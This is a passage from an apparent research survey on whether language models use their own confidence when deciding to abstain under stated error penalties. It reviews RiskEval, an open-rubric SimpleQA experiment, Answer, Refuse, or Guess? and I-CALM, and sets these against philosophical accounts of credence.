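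The last possible advantage is that the confidence score may carry information the model did not have when it decided, since P(True) and verbal confidence often come from a separate query. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 reason about a case several times, then sampled several probability reports from each line of reasoning. Differences between the lines of reasoning explained about half of the variation in the reports for a given case. A confidence score from a fresh conversation may therefore reflect an assessment that the model did not make when it chose to answer. Taking the decision and the score from the same run removes that possibility.

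### Zero and negative gaps

A model can show a gap of zero without using its credences. At t = 0.96, none of the groups in the worked example is worth answering, so the best wrapper abstains on all 100 questions and scores 0, the same as a model that replies "I don't know" to every prompt. Moon's models came close to always abstaining once the prompt limited them to an answer or "I abstain". At t = 0.75 they answered only 9% of the questions, and an external threshold did not reliably beat them, although it answered 17%.

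The gap can also close because a model judges how difficult a question looks. Suppose the top two groups in the worked example were the questions about famous people. A rule to answer only those would score +20, and anyone could write it without examining the model. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tries to control for this with the Delegate Game, in which a model can delegate a question instead of answering it. The game is designed to discourage models from using surface cues of difficulty to guess how certain they should be. The analysis then measures how well these cues still predict delegation after accounting for the model's baseline accuracy or uncertainty.

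Moon applied a related test to the fine-tuned OLMo 3. The model chose which questions to answer better than a policy based on the questions' surface features, but no better than a policy based on other models' accuracy. Moon calls what the model learned a difficulty prior rather than self-knowledge. This result counts against introspection more than against credence. A student who leaves an exam question blank because it looks hard still acts on a low degree of belief, but bases it on the question rather than on an inner sense of knowing the answer.

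A negative gap, in which the instructed model beats the wrapper, usually means a problem with the score or its calibration. Moon fitted a recalibration on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of short factual questions. At a threshold of t = 0.75, the wrapper released 29% of the answers and did worse than always abstaining. It trailed the models' own decisions, made with the "I abstain" line, by 0.071 on the scale that credits abstaining, or 0.28 on the penalty scale. The reverse transfer, from PopQA to TriviaQA, made the wrapper cautious and did no such damage.

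The wrapper can also lose because its confidence score contains less information than the model's decision. In the worked example, a wrapper with a constant confidence of 0.57 abstains on every question at t = 0.75 and scores 0. A model that answers only the top 20 questions scores +16, so the gap is −16. This gap would be better evidence that the model uses private information than any positive gap, provided that question difficulty could not explain the model's choices.

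### What a gap implies about credences

Suppose Model B's gap remains after an experimenter removes the wrapper's advantages. P(True) ranks Model B's answers well, but the model's decisions don't follow that ranking. Whether Model B has credences it doesn't use or has no credences depends on what a credence is.

Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability" (1926) ties the degree of a belief to how far someone is prepared to act on it, and explains people's choices by their beliefs and desires together. On later views based on this, Model B has no credence about whether its answers are right, or at least none that affects how it answers. Its P(True) shows only how it responds to a different question.

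Model A does much better by this standard. Its choices fit an agent that has accurate credences but treats the penalty for an error as between 0.11 and 0.67 points, instead of the 3 points stated in the prompt. They also fit an agent that has inflated credences and accepts the stated penalty. Ramsey's approach infers beliefs and desires together from many choices, so one score at one threshold cannot distinguish these two explanations. A model with a gap like Model A's may therefore have credences and act on them.

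Three years later, Ramsey's *Probability and Partial Belief* replaced the psychological reading with one that treats probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. On this reading, a gap matters because it is an inconsistency. No single set of probabilities fits both the model's reports and its choices under the stated scores, and there is no further question about which of the two reveals the model's real belief.

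*The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* points out that how likely someone thinks a claim is can differ from how likely they think it would be if they bet on it. A stated penalty could cause a similar problem, because it is part of the prompt the model answers, while the wrapper's score comes from a prompt without it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, raise a more basic objection to measuring belief through choices. Bets reveal a person's beliefs because the person wants the money, but a language model can't receive payment, and it's unclear that it would care about money if it could. If Model B is indifferent to the points in the prompt, its random choices reflect that indifference and reveal nothing about its beliefs.

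On a more permissive view, a readable internal estimate is enough for a model to have a credence. Experimenters often proceed as if this were true, crediting a model with a credence of 75% if it puts a probability of 75% on "true" or reports that it is 75% sure. On this view Models A and B both have credences, and the gap measures how badly they use them, which is how Wang and colleagues read their results. But many quantities predict errors without being beliefs. Kamath and colleagues predicted a model's errors partly from the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the length of an answer is not a degree of belief. An estimate has to play some role in the model to count as a credence.

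In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that when researchers attribute credences to language models, they mostly mean real mental states that cause behaviour together with utilities (the mentalist reading), rather than formal constructs derived from an agent's choices (the behaviourist reading). They point out that researchers cite reported confidence and repeated sampling as evidence, not consistent choices, and hope to learn about the model's processing, which a construct derived from its choices could not explain.

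Keeling and Street consider it plausible that language models have degrees of belief, but find the evidence inconclusive. Small classifiers called probes can predict from a model's internal activations, better than chance, whether a statement is true. But the states they detect need not be beliefs. If a model had desires about the statements, and the strength of those desires happened to correlate with truth, a probe could predict truth from them equally well.

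They also doubt that the usual measurements would detect credences even if models had them. A model's stated confidence is sampled, so it could have been a different number. The spread of repeated answers depends on the temperature, which the user sets to make sampling more or less random. Output probabilities are assigned to tokens, but a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition.

These doubts suggest that the confidence score may not be the model's credence, and that its decisions may be better evidence of what that credence is. Wang and colleagues concede that, in their own results, a model's true internal probability may fit its decision to answer better than its stated confidence does. Model A could then be acting correctly on a credence that is too high. A mentalist cannot tell from the gap alone whether the model has no credence, has a credence combined with unexpected utilities,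 or has a credence that was measured badly.

Because behavioural tests are weak, Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model. They ask whether it marks sentences as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses those marks to work out what to output. They count an internal representation as belief-like to the degree that it meets four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across domains, and use. Model B's internal estimate could be accurate and still fall short on use. But a gap in performance tests only whether the model uses the estimate to decide when to abstain. An estimate with no influence on that decision might still strongly influence which answer the model gives.

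Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires to a system if and only if assuming that it acts rationally on them predicts its behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder adopt a version of this test without settling whether it is the right account of belief. For the most capable models, the single number they inferred predicted held-out decisions and reports, ranking outcomes correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. They could also predict decisions under one of the three ways of stating a threshold after fitting the number to the other two. In the best models, one stated probability accounted for over 90% of that predictive power.

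By this standard, a gap like Model A's need not be evidence that a model lacks credences. Smolin and Wilder describe the weaker models as having degrees of belief that they don't hold directly as probabilities. Model B would do badly, because no degree of belief predicts random choices. But Smolin and Wilder tested beliefs about patients, games and experiments, not beliefs about whether the model's own answer was right, and a model could do well on the first kind and badly on the second.

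Dispositionalists can more readily credit Model B with beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes their view as holding that to believe something is to have a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. Answering a true-or-false question correctly is one such disposition and abstaining when unsure is another, so Model B has part of the set. How much of the set it needs is a matter of judgment, and tests in other settings would inform that judgment more than measuring the same gap on a larger sample.

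### What each explanation predicts

Several of these explanations can be true at once, so researchers should run more than one of these tests before attributing a positive gap to a failure to use credences.

| Explanation of a positive gap | Test | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| The model consults no estimate when deciding | Compare with the wrapper at matched coverage | The model picks no better than chance, and the selection part is large |
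| The model consults an estimate but applies the wrong cut-off | Match coverage, then infer the cut-off from choices at several thresholds | The selection part is near 0, and the inferred cut-off differs from the stated one |
| The model does not treat abstaining as an available reply | Name the abstention reply in the prompt, with t unchanged | Coverage starts near 100% and falls sharply |
| The wrapper used labels | Run the wrapper on the raw score | The gap shrinks, and the selection part barely changes |
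| The wrapper saw the finished answer | Take the score before the answer, or let the model write its answer before deciding | The gap shrinks |
| The wrapper released a different answer | Score both policies on one fixed set of answers | The gap shrinks |
| The wrapper used a signal the model lacked when deciding | Take the score and the decision from the same run | The gap shrinks |

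## Frontier models told the penalty

Two experiments from early 2026 told frontier models the penalty for a wrong answer and recorded how often they abstained. Wang and colleagues found that raising the penalty changed almost nothing. Kalai and colleagues found that models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough to score above 0 at the higher penalties. In both experiments, scores usually rose when something other than the model's decision determined which answers to release.

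### RiskEval

Wang and colleagues' test, RiskEval, uses the scoring rule given earlier, with L between 0.1 and 100, so the threshold runs from 9% to 99%. They tested ten models, six of which are the smaller, cheaper versions in their families, such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used all of GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), plus 128 questions per penalty from each of Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K (school maths problems that most of these models get right).

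The prompt described the model as a careful expert test-taker, listed the three scores, and asked for its "best answer" with a numeric confidence. It left out the threshold because Wang and colleagues were testing whether models adapt their own decision rule, rather than whether they can follow one. To maximise its score, a model had to work out for itself that a penalty of 10 requires 91% confidence to answer. A second version of the prompt told the model to use its confidence to decide, and to reply ABSTAIN if it wasn't confident enough.

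A separate parser extracted the decision, the answer and the confidence from each reply, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answer was right. Wang and colleagues then applied the correct threshold to the stated confidence, without recalibrating the confidence, and computed what the model would have scored if it had used that threshold to decide whether to answer.

Two of their measures compare decisions with stated confidence. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model did what its stated confidence called for, which is to answer at or above the threshold and abstain below it. Normalized regret also counts how far off each mistaken decision was. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence and answers at a penalty of 10. By its own estimate, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Dividing the loss of 1.2 by 1 + L, which is 11, gives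 0.109. This is the distance between the stated 80% and the threshold of 90.9%, and the same holds for mistaken abstentions. So

normalized regret = average of |confidence − t|, counting 0 for every decision that matches the stated confidence.

Both measures treat the stated confidence as accurate. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer and never abstained would have perfect policy consistency and no regret at any penalty, however many of its answers were wrong. Qwen3-Next came closest to this on Humanity's Last Exam. Its average stated confidence was 94% and its regret was the lowest of the ten models, but its score was among the worst.

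Normalized utility, the average score divided by 1 + L, is the measure based on actual results. It equals coverage × (accuracy − t), which is also Moon's gain over always abstaining. At penalties of 10 or more, a model that got every question right would score at most 0.09, and one that got every question wrong would score −0.91 or lower.

### What RiskEval found

As the penalty rose, abstention rates stayed almost flat on all three sets of questions. Average stated confidence and its calibration were also flat. Flat confidence is desirable, as the paper's appendix says, because the chance that an answer is correct doesn't depend on the penalty for an error. The abstract, however, counts it against the models. The models lose points because they barely abstain more as the penalty rises.

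On the two harder sets, policy consistency was high at penalties up to 5 and fell abruptly from 10 onwards. A model that simply kept answering would produce the same curve, though Wang and colleagues describe the drop as a shift into unstable behaviour. The threshold rises from 83% to 91% between penalties of 5 and 10, and five of the ten models had an average stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam in that range. If those models kept answering, their decisions would stop matching the threshold.

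Telling models to use their confidence made little difference. Abstention, regret and policy consistency followed nearly the same curves as before. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have a deep prior in favour of answering that simple prompting cannot easily override.

These are the results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above:

| Model | Stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalized regret | Normalized utility, own decisions | Normalized utility, thresholded |
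|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 0.403 | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.847 | 0.619 | 0.117 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.256 | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.192 | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | 0.148 | 0.059 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.772 | 0.274 | 0.135 | −0.842 | −0.185 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.847 | 0.181 | 0.097 | −0.795 | −0.115 |
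| Gemma 3n | 0.875 | 0.373 | 0.069 | −0.862 | −0.295 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.761 | 0.119 | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 0.935 | 0.492 | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

Thresholding raised normalized utility by 0.31 to 0.69, but every number in the last column is still below 0, the score for never answering.

### How much of the gap is knowledge

Most of the gap on Humanity's Last Exam must come from withholding wrong answers rather than picking out right ones. At these penalties, right answers can add at most 0.09 to normalized utility, which is less than a third of the smallest gain in the table.

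GPT-5-nano probably had the best thresholded score because its stated confidence was the lowest. Wang and colleagues also report the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), which is the accuracy of the answers left after discarding the least confident ones, averaged over every share discarded. Gemini 3 Flash had an AUARC of 0.533 and GPT-5-nano had 0.178. Gemini's answers were far better, but its stated confidence was high enough for the wrapper to release many wrong ones. GPT-5-nano's confidence was so low that the wrapper released hardly any.

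Most of these models answered nearly every question, so most of the gap comes from the difference in coverage. Wang and colleagues did not compare the policies at matched coverage.

The claim that models often "know" their own uncertainty also needs qualifying. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was between 47 and 85 percentage points. Calibration was much better on GPQA Diamond, where seven of the ten models were within 20 points. But at penalties of 10 or more, the wrapper's gains there also came mainly from releasing few answers. GPT-5-nano's policy consistency was 0.005, because it answered almost every question even though its stated confidence called for abstaining on almost all of them. Its thresholded score was 0.000, and the best thresholded score of any model was 0.007.

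On GSM8K, the two policies scored within 0.01 of each other for every model, averaged over all penalties. GPT-5-nano scored slightly worse with the threshold (0.425) than without it (0.434). Its stated confidence averaged 81% on problems it nearly always got right, so thresholding withheld some correct answers.

The appendix doesn't specify how the wrapper scored questions the model declined. The parser returned ABSTAIN for these questions, leaving no answer to release, so they presumably stayed at 0 points. If so, the wrapper could withhold answers but not add any.

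GPT-5-mini's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam can hardly have been above its AUARC of 0.265, unless its confidence ranked answers worse than chance. At that accuracy, answering every question would have scored −0.64 or lower. The model scored −0.537, so it must have declined roughly a sixth of the questions or more, though its abstention rate may still have been flat.

If the wrapper worked this way, it used no labels, judged the same answers the model gave, and took the confidence from the same reply, so a better-informed score can't explain the gap.

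### Could the models be following a different estimate?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that verbal confidence may not be the model's real estimate, and used it partly because commercial providers restrict access to anything else. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* supports this concern. In four models, verbal confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 with a separate, calibrated measure of confidence, and was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Each measure also predicted abstention when the other was held fixed. So when a model's decision doesn't match its stated confidence, the decision may depend on something else in the model.

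But a hidden estimate is not enough to explain why abstention stays flat as the penalty changes. At a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 99%. If a model decides by an internal probability and still answers nearly every question at that penalty, that probability must be above 99% for nearly every answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, most of these models got the large majority of their answers wrong. They could have been that overconfident, but a simpler explanation is that they gave the penalty little or no weight. They may have failed to work out what it implied, or they may have had no preference for a higher score.

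### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. They used default settings and did not equalise costs, so the results are not a fair ranking of the four models. Each model received every question both on its own and with a rubric that set t at 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Answers given without the rubric don't depend on the penalty, so the researchers could score the same answers at all four penalties.

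(One of the four models is in some doubt. The *Nature* article lists GPT-5, while OpenAI's instructions for rerunning the experiment, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list GPT-5.2. Both give the same total cost, $2,778.56, so they appear to describe the same run. The name below follows the article.)

They also tested an agreement check. A program asks the model for two independent answers to a question, then shows it both and asks whether they are consistent. If they are, the program returns the first answer; otherwise, it returns "I don't know". At t = 0, where abstaining is pointless, a different prompt picks the better of the two answers.

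The scores at penalties of 0 and 1 were:

| Model | Penalty 0, not stated | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| with agreement check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| with agreement check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| with agreement check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
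| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| with agreement check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The check made a statistically significant difference for every model in every column. When the model had only the bare question, the check lowered accuracy because it discarded some right answers. Kalai and colleagues cite this as a reason to state the rubric, because a developer who looks at accuracy alone would reject a method that cuts errors sharply.

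Kalai and colleagues report that abstention rose with the threshold in all cases but one. Even so, at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below 0 when they decided alone. The agreement check raised every model's score at every stated penalty.

Kalai and colleagues take the negative scores as a sign of overconfidence. But the scores could equally come from models that have accurate confidence estimates and apply too low a cut-off, like Model A in the earlier example.

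### What the agreement check adds

At a penalty of 1, telling the four models the penalty raised their scores by 0.03, 0.13, 0.20 and 0.07, in the order of the table. Running an outside check on their answers to the bare question raised the scores by 0.09, 0.23, 0.19 and 0.07. The check did better for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 and about as well for the other two, although neither the model nor the check was given any information about the penalty. Using both methods together gave all four models their highest scores.

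The same columns also give the shares of right and wrong answers to the bare question, since the score at a penalty of 0 is the share right, and the score at a penalty of 1 is the share right minus the share wrong. From those shares we can work out the score at a penalty of 3. (The shares are percentages of all questions. The table above rounds to two decimals, so these scores could be off by up to 0.025.)

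| Model | Right | Wrong | Right after check | Wrong after check | Score at L = 3 | Score at L = 3 after check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 | −0.83 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 | −0.92 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 | −0.53 | −0.26 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored below 0 when it was told the penalty was 3 and the outside check was not used. With no stated penalty and the outside check, which had no information about the penalty either, it would have scored about +0.34.

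This gain comes partly from removing answers that were more likely to be wrong, whereas most of the RiskEval gap comes just from answering less. The check lowered Gemini's answer rate by 29 points, and about two thirds of the removed answers were wrong, compared with 28% of its answers overall. For GPT-5, about four fifths of the removed answers were wrong, compared with 47% overall. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern. So agreement between two samples carries information about which answers are right, and the models' single answers did not make full use of it. The check does have an advantage over a single answer, because it uses a second attempt at the question.

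A program runs the agreement check after the model has chosen to answer, so the check is outside the model's single decision. But it returns only a yes or a no, so unlike the external thresholds discussed so far, it has no cut-off to raise when the penalty rises. After the check, 87% of Gemini's answers to the bare question were right, 75% of GPT-5's, 71% of Grok's and 63% of Claude's. Gemini's answers were accurate enough for t = 0.75, and GPT-5's just broke even, but none of the four models was accurate enough for t = 0.9.

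Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' method samples ten more answers and counts how many agree, so a developer could adjust the cut-off, requiring six agreements at a low penalty and all ten at a high one. With two samples, the only possible standard is that both agree. Stating the rubric gives the two-sample check some flexibility, because the answers can then include more abstentions, but the model makes any such adjustment.

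### Why abstention was flat in one experiment and rose in the other

Both groups of models abstained too little at high penalties, and both scored below 0 on hard questions. The findings differ only on whether abstention changed at all with the penalty, and several differences between the experiments could explain this.

The wording of the prompt is probably the most important difference. RiskEval asked for the model's best answer in every condition, including the one that told it to abstain when unsure. A model could reasonably take that as a request to answer. Kalai and colleagues added their rubric to an otherwise ordinary question, and their results show that such wording can have a large effect. GPT-5-mini, which RiskEval also tested, left 63.2% of SimpleQA questions unanswered when it received only the question, but only 1.5% when the prompt included a rubric with no penalty for errors.

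When told to guess, GPT-5-mini's share of right answers rose by 5.8 points and its share of wrong answers rose by 55.9. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without the instruction. On this test, then, the model had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong, and the instruction to guess overrode that. This result and the large effect of Moon's "I abstain" line both fit poorly with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that models have a deep prior in favour of answering.

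The prompts also gave different numbers. RiskEval gave the penalty and left models to work out the threshold from it, while Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold directly as the credit for abstaining. This difference probably matters less, because Kalai and colleagues also ran a small test with error penalties and found similar performance.

Smaller factors may also contribute. SimpleQA asks for single facts, and a model may find it easier to notice that it doesn't know a fact than that its solution to a hard science problem is wrong. On GSM8K, an abstention rate that stays flat as the penalty rises is mostly correct, since a model that is right 97% of the time should keep answering until the penalty passes about 32. Kalai and colleagues also tested flagship models, while most of the models in RiskEval were small. With 128 questions, an abstention rate of 20% has a standard error of about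 3.5 percentage points, so RiskEval could have missed a small rise, but not the rise that the penalties called for, from abstaining on almost no questions to abstaining on almost all of them.

In other experiments, models did respond somewhat to the stated penalty or threshold. Moon describes a 2025 experiment with multiple-choice questions in which frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew, and made better choices when the prompt split the decision into steps. Moon also describes a 2026 experiment in which large models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but GPT-4o already abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. That would be correct only if GPT-4o had less than a 10% chance of answering correctly on nearly half the questions. If it didn't, it abstained too often, which is the opposite of the mistake in RiskEval, and a stricter external threshold would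 not have helped.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Kalai and colleagues ran the other's prompt, so nobody can yet say how much of the difference comes from wording. All the models in both experiments date from 2025, and a search found no repeats on models released since mid-2026. Newer models may respond differently to a stated penalty, especially if their developers have begun training them on questions with open rubrics.

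## Splitting the decision into answering, estimating confidence and applying the rule

A developer can also have the model make the decision in steps, by answering the question, estimating the chance that its answer is right, and then applying the scoring rule to that estimate. This approach lies between instructed self-abstention and an external threshold. Each step produces a result that someone can check, which makes errors easier to locate.

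### One question in three arrangements

Suppose a model is asked which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics, with t = 0.75, so a wrong answer loses 3 points. The right answer is St. Louis, but the International Olympic Committee first awarded the Games to Chicago, and the model's best guess is Chicago. If the model gives that guess a 60% chance of being right, it should abstain, because answering would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average.

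A single prompt gives the model the question and the scores, and the model replies "Chicago" or "I don't know". A reply of "Chicago" doesn't show whether the model was overconfident, got the arithmetic wrong or ignored the scores.

A chain of prompts uses three calls. The first asks only the question, and the model answers "Chicago". The second shows the model the question and its answer and asks how confident it is. The third adds that confidence and the scores, and asks whether to give the answer or abstain. If the second call returns 60% and the model still gives "Chicago" in the third, it has misapplied the rule. If the second call returns 90%, the model can calculate the expected score correctly (0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6) and still give a wrong answer.

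The last arrangement keeps the first two calls and replaces the third with code that checks whether the stated confidence exceeds 75%. The code withholds the answer "Chicago" when the stated confidence is 60% and releases it when the confidence is 90%.

| Failure | Single prompt | Chain of prompts | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model overstates its confidence | Possible, but hidden | Possible, and visible in the second reply | Possible, but labelled questions can correct it |
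| The model misapplies the rule | Possible, but hidden | Possible, and visible in the third reply | Impossible |

The chain and the code differ only in the last step, so running both on the same answers and confidences would measure what a model loses by applying the rule itself. Moon tests that step in open models by supplying the probability of being right.

### Answer, refuse, or guess?

The "risk-informing" prompts that Kalai and colleagues credited as a precedent come from Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025). *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* tested six models from 2024 on four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 from medical licensing exams (MedQA), 1,531 on general academic subjects (MMLU) and 448 from GPQA.

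Abstaining always scored 0. In two settings, a right answer gained 1 point and a wrong one lost 8 or 4, which puts the threshold t at 0.89 or 0.80. In two others, a wrong answer lost 1 point and a right one gained 4 or 8, which puts t at 0.20 or 0.11. Since a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, a model should never abstain in those last two settings.

The models abstained more when errors were penalised more heavily, but not enough. On GPQA, GPT-4o abstained on 1% of questions when errors carried no penalty and 6% when each lost 8 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 2% to 5%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2% to 22%. In another setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could only lower the score, yet the three models answered 93%, 94% and 58% of the questions. In the settings that favoured guessing, they abstained on 3% to 6%.

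Wu and colleagues then tested the gamble on its own. One of four boxes holds a prize, and the model can open a box or decline. The scoring was the same as before, and 100 paraphrases replaced boxes with doors, curtains or cards. The three models declined 93% to 100% of the losing gambles and accepted at least 92% of the winning ones.

A later version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, under review for ICLR 2026, adds a manual check of the models' written reasoning. Only 4 of 100 replies to exam questions calculated an expected value, all correctly, compared with 95 of 100 replies to the gamble. In one reply without a calculation, a model that was 95% sure and faced a penalty of 8 abstained because "the potential loss outweighs the potential gain", although answering would have earned 0.55 points on average.

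### What the split gained

Wu and colleagues tried two ways of splitting the decision. A stepwise prompt asked for the answer, the confidence and the decision in one reply. A chain used three calls, as in the Olympics example. They wrote three versions of each prompt and averaged the results. These are the mean scores of the six models (1 is a perfect score):

| Arrangement | MedQA, penalty 8 | MMLU, penalty 8 | GPQA, penalty 8 | GPQA, reward 8, penalty 1 |
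|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores not stated, no option to abstain | −0.619 | −0.412 | −3.661 | 0.410 |
| Scores stated, single prompt | −0.573 | −0.361 | −3.471 | 0.400 |
| Stepwise prompt | −0.600 | −0.389 | −3.434 | 0.392 |
| Chain of prompts | −0.162 | 0.012 | −1.312 | 0.364 |

The stepwise prompt did little, which fits the small effect Wang and colleagues saw when they told models to use their confidence. The chain helped a lot at high penalties. With a penalty of 8, though, only GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the always-abstain baseline, and only on MedQA and MMLU. When guessing had a positive expected score, every arrangement that allowed abstention lowered the average score, and Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to abstain in those cases.

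At a penalty of 8, the chain was only 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points more accurate than the stepwise prompt. Its calibration was worse on MedQA, about the same on MMLU and slightly better on GPQA. The main improvement was in the share of replies that included an expected-value calculation, which rose from 4% to 42% on MedQA, from 11% to 54% on MMLU and from 9% to 50% on GPQA. Wu and colleagues conclude that the chain elicits an ability the model doesn't show when it has to do everything at once.

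The results for individual models on GPQA don't fit that explanation well:

| Model | Replies in the chain that calculate expected value, penalty 8 | Single prompt, penalty 8 | Chain, penalty 8 | Single prompt, reward 4, penalty 1 | Chain, reward 4, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | −3.210 | −0.054 | 0.362 | 0.381 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | −2.503 | −0.413 | 0.434 | 0.447 |
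| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59% | −2.717 | −2.127 | 0.452 | 0.382 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19% | −3.618 | −1.178 | 0.329 | 0.290 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16% | −4.507 | −3.129 | 0.217 | 0.208 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | −4.273 | −0.969 | 0.254 | 0.118 |

GPT-4o mini gained the most at a penalty of 8 and did the calculation least often. It also lost more than half its score when it should have answered everything. Its gain therefore probably came from abstaining more regardless of the scores, which helps when most answers lose points. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the calculation six times as often and gained the least. On MMLU with a penalty of 4, it was the only model that did not do best with the chain.

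GPT-4o did the sums almost every time, and its results suggest a fault in the confidence step. With the chain, it scored −0.054 on GPQA at a penalty of 8 but −1.115 at a penalty of 4, where each error lost half as many points. A likely reason is that it usually stated a confidence between the two thresholds, 80% and 89%, although it got only about half the questions right. The rule then withheld most answers at the penalty of 8 and released them at the penalty of 4. The Olympics example with a stated confidence of 90% shows the same problem, and replacing the third call with code would not have fixed it.

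The models were less well calibrated on MMLU when the second call included their reasoning as well as the letter of their answer. Showing only the letter gave a better final score in 10 of 12 comparisons. Giving a model its own argument for an answer seems to raise its confidence in that answer.

### I-CALM

Chains need extra calls and time. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a single prompt, which includes a request for the model's confidence and payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". The prompt also includes five principles, such as "Always tell the truth" and "Do not make assumptions without evidence". If p is the probability of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so these payoffs imply a threshold of 0.7. A model that abstains must still give its best guess, which shows whether it withheld a right answer or a wrong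 one.

The main test used GPT-5 mini on the 14,267 questions of PopQA, many of them about obscure people and things. (The appendix gives the identifier of a different model, GPT-5.5, beside the name GPT-5 mini.) Removing one part of the prompt at a time had these effects:

| Prompt | Coverage | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 56% | 36% |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% |
| Without stated confidence | 25% | 26% |
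| Without principles | 68% | 42% |

The low coverage without stated confidence was an improvement under the announced payoffs, although Zong and colleagues treat it as a failure because the model withheld many right answers. The full prompt got 64.5% of its answers right, below the 70% threshold, and earned about 4,820 points. Replying "I don't know" to every question would have earned about 5,710. A plain prompt that allowed "I don't know" and mentioned no payoffs answered 29% of the questions with a 22% error rate, which would have earned about 6,370.

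They also compared the full prompt with an external threshold at matched coverage. The external threshold ranked answers by the confidence that the model stated under a separate prompt, without payoffs or principles. It gave fewer errors than the full prompt for GPT-5 mini (32.3% against 35.5%). The full prompt gave slightly fewer errors for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (32.2% against 33.0%) and clearly fewer for Llama 3 8B (51.5% against 57.1%). They report that the full prompt improved abstention quality by an average of 28.7% over the three models, where abstention quality is the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. It fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini and rose by 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama.

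In tests with extreme payoffs and without the principles, Zong and colleagues found that how often the model answers depends far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors. Coverage stayed at 69% when the penalty rose from 1 to 100, although that change moves the threshold from 70% to above 99%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut coverage to about 43%, calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers withheld. With a reward of 40, the model should have abstained every time, because no right answer could earn more than 1 point. (Their table gives a coverage of 56% for the ordinary payoffs, but that figure belongs to the version with the principles.)

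The finding does not carry over to ordinary payoffs. Without the principles, introducing a reward of 0.2 lowered coverage from 85% to 69%, but raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered coverage only to 65%. With the principles, coverage went from 59% to 61% over the same range, although the threshold rose from 60% to 90%. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 lowered coverage by 3 to 11 points in all these settings, usually a bigger drop than from quadrupling the reward. GPT-5 mini seems to have responded to the mention of a reward or penalty but hardly at all to its size, so a developer can't count on getting a stricter standard by changing the size of either one.

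### What a gain from splitting shows

The gains from chaining must come from something that separate calls change, such as what is in the model's context when it decides. Clearer instructions and more text are not enough to explain them, because the stepwise prompt asked for the same three steps in one call and produced almost no gain.

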